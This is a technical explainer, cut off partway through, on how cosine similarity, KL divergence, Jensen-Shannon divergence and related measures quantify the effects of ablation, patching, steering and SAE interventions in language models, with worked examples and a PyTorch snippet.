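# Cosine similarity, KL divergence and Jensen-Shannon divergence as measures of what an intervention changes in a language model

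## Interventions on a language model and the three measures

A language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out how the network arrives at those probabilities. Much of its evidence comes from interventions, which are changes a researcher makes to the network's activations partway through a computation to see what happens afterwards. Activations are the vectors that the network computes at each layer for each token.

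An experiment of this kind needs a measure of how much changed. Researchers mostly use cosine similarity for activations, which compares the directions of two vectors, and Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence or Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) for the model's output, which compare two probability distributions. Papers often report these measures together. For example, *The Illusion of Superposition* (2026), a study of latent reasoning in language models, plots KL divergence, cosine similarity and the change in entropy (how spread out the output distribution is) by layer and token position for the model QwQ-32B. Because the measures apply to different objects, the same intervention can look large by one measure and small by another.

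### From token to output distribution

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". A capable model gives "Rome" a high probability. To compute this probability, the model first replaces each token with an embedding, a vector learned in training. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use, this vector has 768 entries.

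The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. A layer adds two things. Its attention sublayer brings in information from the same position and earlier ones, and its feed-forward sublayer (or MLP) then processes each position separately. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update at layer l as

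h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + f_l

where h is the residual stream, a the attention output and f the feed-forward output. Since layers only add, whatever an early layer writes stays in the sum unless a later layer writes something that cancels it. An intervention at layer 3 therefore reaches the end of the model by two routes: directly, through the sum, and indirectly, through every later layer that takes the altered stream as its input.

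After the last layer the model normalises the residual stream, which in GPT-2 means subtracting the mean of the entries, dividing by their standard deviation and applying a learned scale and shift. Doubling the final vector thus leaves the result practically unchanged. The model then multiplies the normalised vector by the unembedding matrix, which yields one score, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary (50,257 of them in GPT-2). Softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

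P(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If the vocabulary had only two tokens, with logits of 1.10 and 0, the exponentials would be about 3 and 1, and the probabilities would be about 0.75 and 0.25. Logits of 6.10 and 5 would give the same probabilities, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Patching studies therefore often report a logit difference, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". The full list of probabilities is called the output distribution. The model produces one at every position to predict the next token.

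### Kinds of intervention

Suppose a researcher suspects that the feed-forward sublayer of layer 6 supplies the location of the landmark. The site of the intervention is then the output of that sublayer at the last token of "Colosseum". The same operations apply if the site is a single attention head, a neuron or the whole residual stream at some layer.

Zero ablation, the crudest of them, overwrites the activation with zeros. If "Rome" loses its lead, the activation mattered. But zero has no special meaning inside the network, and the later layers may never have received a vector of zeros in training, in which case the damage is weak evidence of what the activation contributed. Mean ablation instead overwrites the activation with its average over a dataset, which Heimersheim and Nanda consider slightly more principled. But an average can also be unlike any real activation, as in Rai and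 colleagues' example of activations that lie on a circle, whose mean is at the centre.

Activation patching avoids this by taking the replacement from a second prompt. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activation at the chosen site, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites the activation there with the saved one. The output usually falls between the outputs the two prompts would give without patching, and the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" show how far it moved. Repeating the procedure at every layer shows where the landmark matters. The second prompt determines what the experiment can find. The Louvre prompt changes the landmark but keeps the language and the type of question fixed, whereas a patch from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would locate where the model represents the language.

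Patching can be done by noising or denoising. Noising replaces activations in a run on the original prompt with those from a corrupted prompt, and tests whether the replaced activations are necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts activations from the original prompt into a run on the corrupted one, and tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric. If component C is active only when both A and B are, noising A alone switches C off, so noising detects A. Denoising A alone does not restore C, because B is still corrupted, so denoising misses A. If either A or B is enough to activate C, denoising detects A and noising misses it.

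Steering adds a vector to an activation without replacing it. The researcher picks a direction v, such as the average activation on texts about Paris minus the average on texts about Rome, and adds αv to the residual stream, where α sets the strength. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) analyses small interventions of this form using the KL divergence between the original output distribution and the perturbed one.

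The last kind of intervention replaces an activation with its reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rebuild activations from a few active features out of a large dictionary. Researchers want this substitution to have little effect. If it has none, that suggests the SAE captured what the rest of the model uses, whereas an ablation with no effect suggests that the activation was unused or that other components made up for its loss.

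All of these differ only in what the researcher writes at the site. If x is the original activation there, subtracting x from the new value gives the change vector:

| Intervention | New value at the site | Change vector |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −x |
| Mean ablation | m, the dataset mean | m − x |
| Activation patching | y, the activation from the second prompt | y − x |
| Steering | x + αv | αv |
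| SAE substitution | r, the reconstruction | r − x |

Only steering applies the same change vector to every prompt. In the other rows, the change depends on x, so its size varies between prompts even though the procedure is fixed.

### Clean run, intervened run and where to compare them

Every measurement compares a clean run, in which the model processes an input without an intervention, with an intervened run, in which it processes the same input with one. The patching literature also uses "clean" for the prompt that elicits the behaviour under study, which invites confusion. In a denoising experiment, the patched run processes the corrupted prompt, so the clean run in our sense is the ordinary run on that corrupted prompt. Rai and colleagues compare these two runs to see how much of the original answer the patch recovers.

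The two runs first differ at the site, and the differences spread from there to later layers and later tokens. Positions before the site keep the same activations and predictions because they cannot attend to later positions. Activations in earlier layers at the site's own position are also unchanged.

Comparing activations with and without the intervention, at the site where it is applied, measures the change the researcher made. For steering, that change is αv by construction, so the researcher learns nothing about the model from the comparison. For an SAE substitution, the change is the SAE's reconstruction error, which may be worth reporting as a fact about the SAE.

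Comparing residual streams at a later layer shows whether the disturbance has grown, shrunk or changed direction. *ScopeSAE* (2026) takes the cosine similarity between final-layer hidden states before and after clamping, which means holding chosen SAE features at a set value. The paper interprets a result close to 1 as a sign that the effect stayed largely within its intended direction. This is a fairly large inference, because such a result shows only that the final vector points in almost the same direction as before. Researchers can also measure something narrower than the whole stream. Heimersheim and Nanda mention one head's attention to a particular word, the activation of a key neuron or SAE feature, and the projection of an activation onto a probe (a direction trained to detect some property).

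At the output, researchers compare the two runs' distributions over the next token. Comparing them at more than one position only makes sense if both runs receive the same tokens. If each run continued with its own text, the inputs would soon differ, and the comparison would mix the effect of the intervention with the effect of the new text. Researchers usually prevent this with teacher forcing, which means feeding both runs one fixed text regardless of what they predict. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) uses teacher forcing to compute JSD between the baseline and intervened distributions at each position.

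### The four quantities

**Cosine similarity** of two vectors u and w is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, w) = (u · w) / (‖u‖ ‖w‖)

For u = (3, 4) and w = (4, 3), the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees. The cosine ranges from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (same direction) and has no unit. It is undefined if either vector is zero. This is the case at the site of a zero ablation, but usually not in the residual stream around it, where the other components' contributions remain.

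To compare the divergences, suppose again that the vocabulary has two tokens. The clean run gives P = (0.5, 0.5) and the intervened run gives Q = (0.75, 0.25), so the intervention changes the logit difference from 0 to 1.10.

**KL divergence** averages the log ratio of the two probabilities, with the first distribution supplying the weights:

KL(P || Q) = Σ_i P(i) ln( P(i) / Q(i) )

One way to understand it goes through surprise. The surprise of an outcome is minus the logarithm of its probability, and Nielsen (2025), in *Two Types of Geometric Jensen–Shannon Divergences*, describes KL informally as the information lost when Q stands in for P. It is the extra surprise, on average, of someone who expects Q while the outcomes come from P. In the example,

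KL(P || Q) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.25) = −0.203 + 0.347 = 0.144

KL is in nats when the logarithm is natural and in bits when its base is 2. Dividing nats by ln 2, about 0.693, converts them to bits, so 0.144 nats is 0.208 bits. KL is zero only when the distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit.

Exchanging the two distributions changes the value:

KL(Q || P) = 0.75 ln(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.5) = 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131

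KL(clean || intervened) is the forward KL, and KL(intervened || clean) is the reverse KL. These labels depend only on which distribution the writer treats as the starting point, so if a paper reports "the KL divergence" without giving the order, readers cannot tell which of the two it is.

**Jensen-Shannon divergence** removes the choice of order by measuring both distributions from their midpoint M = (P + Q)/2:

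JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P || M) + ½ KL(Q || M)

Here M = (0.625, 0.375). The divergence of P from M is 0.0323 and that of Q from M is 0.0354, so the JSD is their average, 0.034 nats. An equivalent formula, convenient for checking code, is the entropy of M minus the average entropy of P and Q, where entropy is −Σ P(i) ln P(i). This gives 0.6616 − 0.6277, also 0.034. JSD ranges from 0 to ln 2 (0.693 nats, or exactly 1 bit), and it reaches ln 2 when no token has positive probability under both distributions. Its square root satisfies the triangle inequality, so it is a distance in the mathematical sense. Some authors report this square root, 0.184 here, under the similar name Jensen-Shannon distance.

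Both divergences predate language models by decades. Kullback and Leibler (1951), in *On information and sufficiency*, generalised Shannon's definition of information into a measure for telling statistical populations apart. Lin (1991), *Divergence measures based on the Shannon entropy*, is the standard reference for JSD, although Nielsen (2021), in *On a Variational Definition for the Jensen-Shannon Symmetrization of Distances*, points out that Robin Sibson's 1969 work already contained it as a special case.

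**Total variation distance** is less common in interpretability papers but the easiest of the four to interpret. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ_i | P(i) − Q(i) |

The example gives ½ (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25, which means that a quarter of the probability moved from one token to the other. The total probability of any set of tokens differs between the two runs by at most 0.25. The measure ranges from 0 to 1, has no unit, and does not depend on the order of the distributions.

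The same change in the output gives values of 0.144, 0.131, 0.034 and 0.25. The JSD value, 0.034, is the smallest, but the raw numbers cannot be ranked against each other because JSD cannot exceed 0.693 and KL has no upper limit.

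## Measuring change in activations with cosine similarity

To measure how an intervention changes a model's activations, a researcher saves the activation vector at the same layer and token position in a clean run and an intervened run, then computes the cosine of the two vectors. The computation is simple, but choosing the vectors and knowing what value to expect are harder. A cosine of 0.99 can occur when the activations barely change or when nearly everything specific to the input is reversed.

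### Choosing the layer, the position and the vectors

Since a comparison at the site only measures the change the researcher made, anyone who wants to learn about the model needs at least one layer after it. (Some researchers also take the cosine between a layer's input and its output as a guide to the layer's importance, but there both vectors come from the same run.)

The researcher should also leave out the tokens before the site, because their cosine is exactly 1 and including them pulls the average towards 1. The first token of the sequence needs separate treatment even when the intervention reaches it. Many models compute a few enormous values there, in the same entries of the vector whatever the text, so a moderate intervention can hardly change the vector's direction. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes an attempt to eliminate these values by giving models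 of 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their answer, but the same start-token outlier formed again inside that channel.

The researcher then chooses which form of the vectors to compare. Below, x is the clean activation, x′ is the intervened one, m is the mean activation over a dataset, s is the standard deviation of each dimension (entry of the vector) over the same dataset, and Δ is a change vector, x′ − x.

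| Vectors | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | cos(x, x′) | How far did the whole vector turn? |
| Mean-centred activations | cos(x − m, x′ − m) | How far did the part turn that sets this input apart from the average? |
| Standardised activations | cos((x − m)/s, (x′ − m)/s) | The same, with every dimension on a common scale |
| Change vectors | cos(Δ₁, Δ₂) | Did two changes point the same way? |

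Both m and s should be computed from clean runs, and the same values should be used for both vectors. Steering, for example, moves the mean of the intervened runs at the site to m + αv. If a researcher centred the intervened activations on that mean, they would also subtract the intervention and get a cosine of 1.

### What happens to length

Multiplying a vector by a positive number leaves its cosine with any other vector unchanged. So if an intervention doubles an activation or shrinks it to a hundredth of its length, the cosine between the original and changed activations is 1. Whether this is a defect depends on what the researcher rescales.

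For the whole residual stream at the end of the model, it is close to the right answer. Most current open models normalise with RMSNorm, a simpler relative of GPT-2's normalisation that skips the subtraction of the mean. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, write it as

x̄ = g ⊙ x / RMS(x), with RMS(x) = ‖x‖ / √d

where d is the number of dimensions, g a learned vector of scale factors and ⊙ multiplication entry by entry. Doubling x doubles RMS(x) too, so the output distribution stays practically the same, as it does in GPT-2.

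Rescaling the stream halfway through the model can change the stream's direction in later layers. Each later sublayer normalises its input, so rescaling the input doesn't change the output, a property Patrawala and colleagues call layernorm blindness. But the model adds that output to a vector of a different length. Suppose the stream is (4, 0) and the next layer adds (0, 3), which gives (4, 3). If the researcher first doubles the stream to (8, 0), the layer still adds (0, 3) and the result is (8, 3). The cosine between the two runs is 1 at the site of the intervention and 0.96 one layer later.

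Rescaling a single component's contribution also changes the direction of the stream. Suppose one attention head writes (0, 1) and everything else in the stream sums to (3, 0). Doubling the head's output changes the stream from (3, 1) to (3, 2), and the cosine between these two vectors is 0.965. The final normalisation doesn't undo this change in direction, because it divides the whole vector by one number. A researcher who compared only the head's own outputs, (0, 1) and (0, 2), would get a cosine of 1 and miss the intervention, so comparisons of component outputs should include the ratio of their lengths as well as the cosine.

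### Cosine at the site mostly reports the dose

Many interventions add a vector that has little to do with the activation already there. Let v be orthogonal to x, so that x · v = 0, and let its length be r times the length of x. Then

x · (x + v) = ‖x‖²

‖x + v‖ = √(‖x‖² + r²‖x‖²) = ‖x‖ √(1 + r²)

and dividing the dot product by the two lengths gives

cos(x, x + v) = 1 / √(1 + r²)

| Relative length r | Cosine | Angle |
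|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 6° |
| 0.5 | 0.894 | 27° |
| 1 | 0.707 | 45° |
| 2 | 0.447 | 63° |

As long as v is orthogonal to x, the cosine depends on how much of v the researcher added, not on v's direction.

Near-orthogonality is also expected in a space with thousands of dimensions. If two independent random vectors in d dimensions have normally distributed entries and are scaled to length 1, the squares of each vector's entries sum to 1, so they average 1/d. The cosine is the sum of the d products of matching entries. Each product has mean 0 and average square 1/d². When the sum is squared, the cross terms average to 0 because positive and negative signs are equally likely. The variance of the sum is therefore d × 1/d² = 1/d, as Patrawala and colleagues prove in more detail, and the typical size of the cosine is 1/√d. That is 0.036 for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small and 0.016 for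 the 4,096 of Llama 3.1 8B.

Real steering vectors are not random, and some do lean towards or away from the activation. If c is the cosine between v and x, the formula becomes

cos(x, x + v) = (1 + rc) / √(1 + 2rc + r²)

For r = 0.5, a c of 0.1 raises the cosine similarity from 0.894 to 0.904, and a c of −0.1 lowers it to 0.886, so the value still depends almost entirely on r. If a researcher steers towards honesty and measures a cosine similarity of 0.89 at the intervention site, the result shows that the steering vector was about half as long as the activation, but a random vector of that length would have given nearly the same value.

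Cosine similarity also changes little when the dose is small. For small r the formula is approximately 1 − r²/2, so halving the dose brings the result about four times closer to 1. A change a tenth as long as the activation lowers the cosine by only 0.005, which rounding to two decimals hides. This is another reason not to read a final-layer cosine close to 1 as *ScopeSAE* does. If the change was short compared with the final vector, the cosine would be close to 1 whichever way the change pointed.

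The formula still applies at later layers, but the researcher no longer sets r and c. They depend on how the model has transformed the disturbance, so they are worth measuring separately.

### A few dimensions can decide the result

The vectors (100, 3, 4) and (100, −3, −4) have a cosine similarity of 0.995, because their dot product is 10,000 − 9 − 16 = 9,975 and both squared lengths are 10,025. Without the first entry, the vectors are (3, 4) and (−3, −4), and their cosine similarity is −1. If an intervention reversed the sign of every entry except one large one, cosine similarity would therefore show almost no change.

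The 0.995 is correct. The change vector, (0, −6, −8), has a length of 10, and the activation has a length of about 100, so the whole vector turned by only a few degrees. The researcher has to decide whether the first entry should have that much weight. The same imbalance can also produce a low cosine, because setting the first entry of (100, 3, 4) to zero and leaving the others alone gives 0.05.

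Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, showed that early transformers contain such dimensions, which they called rogue dimensions. The cosine is a sum with one term per dimension,

cos(u, w) = Σ_i u_i w_i / (‖u‖ ‖w‖)

so one can calculate each dimension's share of it. They did this for GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, all with 768 dimensions, using 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia articles. In the final layer of GPT-2 the average cosine between two random tokens was 0.885, and three dimensions supplied 97% of it, the largest alone 76%. In layer 11 of XLNet the average was 0.981, and one dimension supplied 99.6%. In Word2Vec, an older model with one fixed vector per word, the top dimension supplied 3%.

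A dimension that contributes a large share of the average cosine would do little harm if its value were nearly the same for every token. It would add about the same amount to every cosine, and the differences between cosines would still come from the other dimensions. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore removed the top dimensions and calculated how much of the variance in the original cosines was explained by the cosines calculated without them (r²). With one dimension removed, the figure was 3% in the final layer of XLNet, 5% in layer 11 of BERT and 82% in the final layer of GPT-2. With three removed, the GPT-2 figure fell to 23%. A few dimensions therefore largely determined which tokens counted as similar in these layers.

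Those are small models from 2018 and 2019, but extreme values are common in recent ones too. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran 24 checkpoints from the Qwen, Gemma, Ling and gpt-oss families on the same 5,000 texts. Following an established definition, they counted an activation as massive if its absolute value was above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median absolute value in the same vector. Twenty checkpoints had at least one massive activation. The model's largest value was in the residual stream in 22 of the 24.

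| Model | Largest absolute value | Median absolute value in the same vector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 3.14 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.94 |
| Gemma 3 27B (instruction-tuned) | 696,320 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (does not meet the definition) | 956 | 3.42 |

If a vector has one such value, 17,664, and 4,095 other entries of magnitude 3.14, reversing the sign of all the other entries gives a vector whose cosine similarity with the original is 0.9997.

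The severity of this problem varies by model, layer and token position. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports maximum values of only 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B, compared with about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Chen and colleagues found a similar maximum, 7,968, for the same Qwen model. In Qwen2.5 and gpt-oss, the maximum rises sharply in the early or middle layers and then stays high, whereas in Qwen3.5 and Gemma it grows with depth. Averaging over all positions also hides a difference between tokens. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, Timkey and van Schijndel found a mean cosine similarity above 0.99 between tokens in the first position and 0.623 between tokens in other positions.

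Massive activations are particularly likely to distort the cosine between a clean and an intervened run, because both runs process the same input. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces these activations to one layer, after which the residual stream carries them forward, and finds that their properties stay highly consistent across inputs. An intervention after that layer leaves them in both runs, which keeps the cosine near 1. An earlier intervention might prevent them from forming, and the cosine would then drop sharply even if the rest of the vector hardly changed.

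An easy precaution is to compute the same cosine between unrelated inputs. *Lost in State Space* (2026) does this for Mamba, a non-transformer language model, using ten sentences about topics such as cats, quantum mechanics and pizza. The model's raw final states had a mean cosine of 0.9999, so a clean and an intervened state with a cosine of 0.999 would be further apart than the average pair of these sentences. Averaging the same model's outputs over tokens instead gave a mean cosine of 0.453 between sentences.

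### Does the model use the dominant dimensions?

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the dimensions that dominate cosine also dominate the model's predictions, which would justify their weight. They set one dimension at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and measured the effect of each ablation as the forward KL, averaged over 10,000 output distributions. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dimensions that dominate cosine barely changed the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. Rogue dimensions often affected the output more than ordinary ones did, but the size of their effect had no fixed relation to their share of the cosine.

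That result does not justify deleting every large dimension. *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) masked single dimensions of a language model and measured its accuracy on abstract algebra questions. Masking most dimensions made a negligible difference, but masking any of a very small number caused a sharp drop in accuracy. This experiment used task accuracy, whereas Timkey and van Schijndel used KL divergence, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that researchers need to test a dominant dimension in the model and layer they are studying before ignoring it.

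### Centring and standardising

Subtracting the mean removes the constant part of a dominant dimension. If the dataset mean is (100, 0, 0), the two vectors of the earlier example become (0, 3, 4) and (0, −3, −4), and their cosine is −1. But the subtraction leaves the dimension's variation in place. Suppose its standard deviation is 20, those of the other two are 3 and 4, and the input happens to lie above the mean, so that the activations are (120, 3, 4) and (120, −3, −4):

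- The raw vectors have a cosine of 0.997.
- Centring gives (20, 3, 4) and (20, −3, −4), with a cosine of 0.88.
- Standardising, which also divides each entry by its standard deviation, gives (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1), with a cosine of −0.33.

Timkey and van Schijndel saw the same pattern in real activations. They compared several corrections by how well the resulting similarities between words agreed with human ratings in four datasets. Centring alone helped in most models but failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions vary widely. Standardising worked best and improved on the raw vectors almost everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Another correction, all-but-the-top, subtracts the mean and removes the top principal components (here seven), which are the directions of greatest variance. It was generally effective, but agreement was poor in the final layers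 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

A researcher without a dataset from which to estimate m and s can replace each entry by its rank within the vector and correlate the ranks (Spearman correlation). An entry of 17,664 then counts only as the largest. In Timkey and van Schijndel's tests, this improved agreement in every layer, though often by less than standardising did. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) reports a compatible result for models that turn whole texts into vectors. Where a few coordinates dominated, the measures that beat cosine either used ranks or summed absolute differences without squaring them.

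All this evidence comes from comparing different words or texts. In those comparisons, standardising recovers information that is lost in raw cosine, and there is no obvious reason why it should fail to do so for clean and intervened runs. But the evidence does not show that standardised cosine tracks the effect of an intervention. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies dimensions that hardly vary, including any that have no effect on later layers. How strongly those layers respond to a dimension depends on their weights, which activation statistics do not include. It is sensible to report both raw and standardised values, since a large gap between them is a sign that a few dimensions largely determine the raw value.

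### Comparing change vectors

Subtracting the clean activation from the intervened one cancels whatever the two runs share, including any massive activation that the intervention did not change. The cosine between two of these change vectors shows whether the changes point the same way. The changes may come from two methods at one site, one method on two prompts, or one intervention at two depths of the residual stream. Centring the activations first does not affect this cosine, because m cancels in the subtraction, but standardising them does.

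Some of these cosines follow from the intervention itself. Steering adds the same vector on every prompt, so at the site of the intervention its changes on any two prompts have a cosine of 1. Zero ablation produces the changes −x₁ and −x₂, whose cosine equals that of the two original activations. In the final layer of GPT-2, this would average 0.885 for random tokens, which a reader might mistake for proof that the ablation has a consistent effect. Mean ablation produces m − x₁ and m − x₂, where m is the mean activation, so their cosine equals that of the centred activations.

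Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, compared the change vectors of several methods that should all make a model write about a given topic, such as coffee or yoga. They used GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The methods were the logit lens, the tuned lens, SAE features, linear probes and steering vectors. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to an activation in the middle of the model to get a score for every vocabulary token. To intervene, the researchers raised the score of a token such as "yoga" and mapped the scores back into an activation. The tuned lens works the same way but applies a learned linear transformation to the activation before the unembedding matrix.

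The two lenses produced changes very similar to each other. So did probes and steering vectors, probably because the researchers trained both on the same sentence pairs. SAE changes were somewhat similar in direction to those from probes and steering vectors but nearly orthogonal to those from the lenses, even on topics where every method succeeded. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the lenses find directions tied to the next token, while the other methods find directions that relate more to past tokens. Two changes can therefore have a low cosine similarity and still produce the same visible result.

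Reconstruction error may cause part of the angle. The SAE change is calculated as the edited reconstruction minus the original activation, so it includes this error and is not zero even without an edit. Subtracting the unedited reconstruction instead would isolate the effect of editing the feature.

To judge whether a cosine between change vectors is high or low, we need to know what values occur by chance. Cosines between random directions in d dimensions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1/√d, or 0.016 at d = 4,096. Cosines between real vectors in a model vary more. Patrawala and colleagues measured them for the contributions that adjacent layers of Llama 3.1 8B add to the residual stream, pairing one layer's contribution at one token with the next layer's at a different token to break any connection between the layers. The cosines had a mean of −0.004 and a standard deviation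 of 0.033, about twice the value for random directions. The spread is wider because the contributions vary more along some directions than others, with 500 to 800 of the 4,096 principal components holding 80% of their variance. Random vectors would have the same spread in a space of roughly 940 dimensions. A cosine of −0.1 is therefore only three standard deviations from zero, rather than the six that 1/√d implies. Shuffling the pairs in this way is easy and gives a better chance level than 1/√d.

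Against that standard, Patrawala and colleagues found that adjacent layers partly cancel each other. In five of the seven model families they studied, adjacent layers' contributions at the same token had an average cosine of about −0.2. To test the effect causally, they scaled one layer's contribution up or down. The next layer's opposing output changed roughly in proportion, though its growth tapered off once the contribution exceeded about twice its normal size.

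This matters for interventions because the next layer may remove part of what the researcher adds. If Δ is the perturbation and δ is the resulting change in the next layer's output, the paper counts δ as a correction when cos(δ, Δ) < 0. The total change in the residual stream after that layer is Δ + δ, which is shorter along Δ than Δ alone unless the correction overshoots. The cosine between Δ and the total change a few layers later therefore shows whether the original direction survived, and the ratio of their lengths shows how much of it did.

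The same calculation can check a simplified stand-in for a model, such as one in which SAE-like components replace the feed-forward sublayers. The researcher perturbs the model and the stand-in in the same way, subtracts each one's clean activations from its perturbed activations, and compares the two change vectors at every later layer. Comparing raw activations instead would raise the stand-in's score for reproducing the clean run, even if it responded incorrectly to the perturbation.

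### Relative L2 distance and explained variance

The simplest way to restore the information about length is the relative L2 distance, the length of the change vector divided by the length of the clean activation:

relative L2 = ‖x′ − x‖ / ‖x‖

This relative length is the r of the orthogonal-addition formula, extended to changes in any direction. Bhalla and colleagues use it to compare their methods on one scale, because the strength setting α means something different in each method. In one of their examples on Gemma 2 2B, a logit-lens edit with a relative length of 0.6 made the model mention yoga in otherwise sensible text, while the SAE example needed 0.9. Across the models tested, edits with SAEs, probes and steering vectors had to be considerably larger than edits with the lenses to succeed at a reasonable rate.

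If q = ‖x′‖ / ‖x‖ is the ratio of the two lengths, the quantities are connected by

(relative L2)² = 1 + q² − 2q cos(x, x′)

so any two of them usually determine the third. Relative L2 alone is ambiguous. It equals 1 if the intervention doubles the activation (q = 2, cosine 1) and also if it turns the activation by 60 degrees at constant length (q = 1, cosine 0.5). It is 1 for every zero ablation as well, where the cosine is undefined. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, follow the same logic for image classifiers. They report cosine for the direction of the activations together with mean squared error for their absolute values, on the grounds that the two capture complementary changes.

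Dominant dimensions also distort L2 distance. Timkey and van Schijndel repeated their analysis with Euclidean distance and confirmed that the distance between different tokens depends on these dimensions much as cosine does. When a clean run and an intervened run share a large entry, it cancels in the numerator of the relative change but remains in the denominator, ‖x‖, so the relative change looks small. Dividing by ‖x − m‖ instead removes the constant part of that entry from the denominator.

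Explained variance builds this correction in. Researchers use it mainly for SAE substitution, where x̂ is the reconstruction of x and the sums run over many tokens:

explained variance = 1 − Σ ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ ‖x − m‖²

An explained variance of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the SAE does no better than always returning the mean. Explained variance can differ greatly from cosine similarity. Suppose the mean activation has length 100 and each activation deviates from it by a perpendicular vector of length 10. A useless SAE that returned the mean for every input would have a cosine similarity of 0.995 and a relative L2 distance of 0.10, but an explained variance of 0.

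High explained variance is weaker evidence when a few directions hold most of the variance. *Model Internal Sleuthing* reports that one or two principal components account for 50 to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of models with large activations there, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B. In Llama-3-8B, it takes hundreds of components to account for the same share. An SAE for such a Qwen layer could score fairly well by reproducing two directions and losing the rest, so it is worth also computing explained variance on standardised activations with the first token left out.

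## Measuring change in the output distribution with KL divergence

Researchers use KL divergence to check whether an intervention changed what the model predicts, because measures on activations cannot show this. Below, p is the clean output distribution and q is the intervened one. Forward KL is KL(p || q), and reverse KL is KL(q || p).

### Computing KL from two sets of logits

The inputs are two logit vectors for the same position, z from the clean run and z′ from the intervened run. The researcher applies log-softmax to z to get the log-probabilities ln p_i = z_i − ln Σ_j exp(z_j), and to z′ to get ln q_i in the same way. The researcher then subtracts ln q_i from ln p_i for every token, multiplies each difference by p_i and sums the results over the vocabulary.

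Suppose a model has only three tokens to choose from after "The Colosseum is in", and an intervention lowers the logit of "Rome" by 1 and raises that of "Paris" by 1:

| Token | z | z′ | p | q | ln p − ln q | Times p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 3 | 2 | 0.844 | 0.468 | 0.589 | 0.4968 |
| Paris | 1 | 2 | 0.114 | 0.468 | −1.411 | −0.1612 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0.042 | 0.063 | −0.411 | −0.0173 |

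The last column sums to a forward KL of 0.318 nats. Individual terms can be negative, but the true total never is, so a negative reported KL means there was a rounding error or a bug.

Rounding matters when the KL is small, because the KL is then a sum of much larger positive and negative terms that nearly cancel. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If the leading logits fall in that range, rounding alone can produce a KL of about 0.001 nats when the probability is spread over many tokens. Converting the logits to 32 or 64 bits before log-softmax prevents further errors but does not restore digits already lost to rounding. A researcher who cares about values that small should also run the last matrix multiplication in higher precision, or at least compute the KL between a 16-bit and a 32-bit clean run to see how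 much comes from rounding.

Software adds its own traps. PyTorch's *KLDivLoss*, the built-in function in a widely used machine learning library, takes its arguments in the opposite order to the usual notation: for KL(p || q) the first argument is ln q and the second is p. Its default setting, "mean", divides by the number of entries, including the vocabulary, so a value for GPT-2 comes out 50,257 times too small. The documentation recommends "batchmean" instead, which divides only by the size of the first dimension. If the logits are arranged as texts × positions × vocabulary, the result is the KL summed over all positions of an average text, and it grows with the length of the text. Writing the formula out avoids these problems and gives one value per position in each direction:

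```
log_p = torch.log_softmax(clean_logits.double(), dim=-1)
log_q = torch.log_softmax(intervened_logits.double(), dim=-1)
forward_kl = (log_p.exp() * (log_p - log_q)).sum(dim=-1)
reverse_kl = (log_q.exp() * (log_q - log_p)).sum(dim=-1)
```

### Choosing the direction

Forward KL weights each token by its probability in the clean run, so it reflects how much the intervention lowered the probability of the tokens the clean model predicted. Reverse KL weights each token by its probability in the intervened run, so it reflects how unlikely the new predictions are under the clean model.

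Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, state when each becomes very large. Forward KL does so when q gives a low probability to something likely under p, and reverse KL when q gives a high probability to something unlikely under p. Suppose the clean model is torn between two tokens and gives a third almost nothing, p = (0.500, 0.499, 0.001). One intervention removes the second token, and another moves half of the probability to the third:

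| Intervention | q | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes a likely token | (0.998, 0.001, 0.001) | 2.75 | 0.68 |
| Promotes an unlikely token | (0.2500, 0.2495, 0.5005) | 0.69 | 2.76 |

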